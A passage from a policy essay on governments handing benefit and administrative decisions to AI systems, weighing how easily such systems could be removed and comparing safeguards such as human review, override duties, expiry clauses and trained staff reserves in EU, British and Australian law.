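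Most of this would take far more automation than exists today. Pay for human work still makes up around 60% of US national income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues say has been remarkably stable for over a century. AI would have to take over a large part of that work before the state could do without taxes on wages, and machines would have to replace most police and soldiers before a government could enforce its orders without people to carry them out. Replacing caseworkers and policy analysts takes much less automation. It would remove a smaller check on governments, which is that officials can leak a memo or complain to an MP, as insiders did over the Andover workhouse. Protest could still work in such a state, but people might learn later about decisions they would want to protest.

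### Why software might be easier to remove than an agency

An AI system lacks most of what protects an appointed body. It has no fixed term, no statute guaranteeing its independence, and no voters or members of parliament who will defend it for its own sake. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems don't build independent power bases as officials can, provided people succeed in controlling them. A health secretary who wants to absorb NHS England has to settle the pay and careers of thousands of people, but a minister who wants an AI system to decide benefit claims by different rules doesn't have to negotiate with it or compensate it.

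She can also experiment in ways that no one can with a central bank. Before she switches anything off, she could have officials decide the same 5,000 claims as the system and review every case where the two disagree. If the officials do better on refusals, she can give them the refusals first and the rest later. She could also run a second company's system alongside the first, and end the first contract if the second does better. Australia took none of these precautions with its aged-care tool, which it introduced without a trial.

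AI could also speed up the return to human staff. A new official with a good AI assistant might handle claims competently after three weeks instead of three months. That would help only if she learned enough to disagree with the assistant, since otherwise she would just be signing the assistant's decisions.

The company that supplies the system does have interests, and may have lobbyists to pursue them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* points out that governments often have to accept a supplier's standard tools and terms, which weakens their bargaining position. In Britain, governments made energy suppliers responsible for insulating homes, which meant cutting demand for the suppliers' own product. Most suppliers treated the work as an obligation and passed it to contractors. A company whose contract requires it to train the officials who will replace its software would have a similar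 reason to do the minimum.

A ministry can partly protect itself with a contract that gives it ownership of the instructions, the records and a set of test cases, so that a new supplier could take over. But changing suppliers doesn't by itself return a decision to people, and a ministry could do so repeatedly without employing anyone who understood the benefit.

The argument that AI systems would be easy to remove is fairly persuasive for administration, as long as some trained staff remain. It is weaker for policy design, where Britain took years to rebuild its knowledge of energy even though plenty of experts were available.

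### Safeguards, and which ones governments have tried

| Safeguard | Legal position in late 2026 | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews a single decision on request | A right in EU and British law, with exceptions. Australia has no general right for automated decisions | Yes |
| Officials can override or stop the system | A future duty for high-risk AI in the EU. Partly restored in Australian aged care | Yes, but the EU duty is untested |
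| Authority to use the system expires unless renewed | No general duty | Yes, for appointed bodies and limited trials |
| Trained staff stay in reserve | No general duty on ministries | Mostly by accident |

EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, though a government can authorise them through a law with suitable safeguards. A government could try to avoid the restriction by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain relaxed its version of the restriction in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept a right to human intervention, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

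Human review corrects individual cases but can leave the rule behind them unchanged, as the Robodebt tribunal decisions did. It has the added benefit of keeping people on staff who can decide a claim themselves. If 3% of the claimants in the staffing example asked for a review and each review took an hour, the ministry would need 20 such people.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system. Systems that judge eligibility for public benefits count as high-risk. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so there is no evidence yet of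 how well they work.

Australia has moved slowly since Robodebt. The government held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney MP's bill of 7 September 2026 would require human override for high-risk decisions and give people a right to a quick review. The government is developing its own safeguards and so is unlikely to support the bill, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Meanwhile, automated tools are spreading to disability support (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*).

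Some weaker checks already exist. Senate committees ask whether a proposed system would apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual case, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026). From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also disclose certain automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). An older person would learn from the disclosure that software had set her funding, but it wouldn't let anyone change the amount.

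An expiry clause would end a ministry's authority to use a system after, say, five years unless parliament voted to renew it. America's six-year Medicare trial has a similar limit. But parliament might keep renewing the authority, as happened with the Poor Law Commission. Renewal would be almost automatic for a benefit system with no staff to take over, because the alternative would be to stop paying people.

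An expiry clause therefore needs people ready to take over the decisions. This may be the most valuable of these safeguards, and it is the one governments have least often tried on purpose. England could restore its students' grades in days because teachers had already submitted them, and Australia still had its aged-care assessors, but neither government had planned these as a backup. The nearest deliberate example is in finance. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have an exit plan for outside technology that supports their critical functions.

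A reserve can be inexpensive. In the staffing example, the ministry would need only 11 officials to decide 5% of claims by hand. If each could train four recruits in three months, and everyone then trained four more in the next three, the ministry would have 275 people, more than the 222 it needs. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that recruits are available and that trainers settle no claims in the meantime. The ministry could check how optimistic it is by switching the system off for a day each year and counting how many claims its staff settled correctly.
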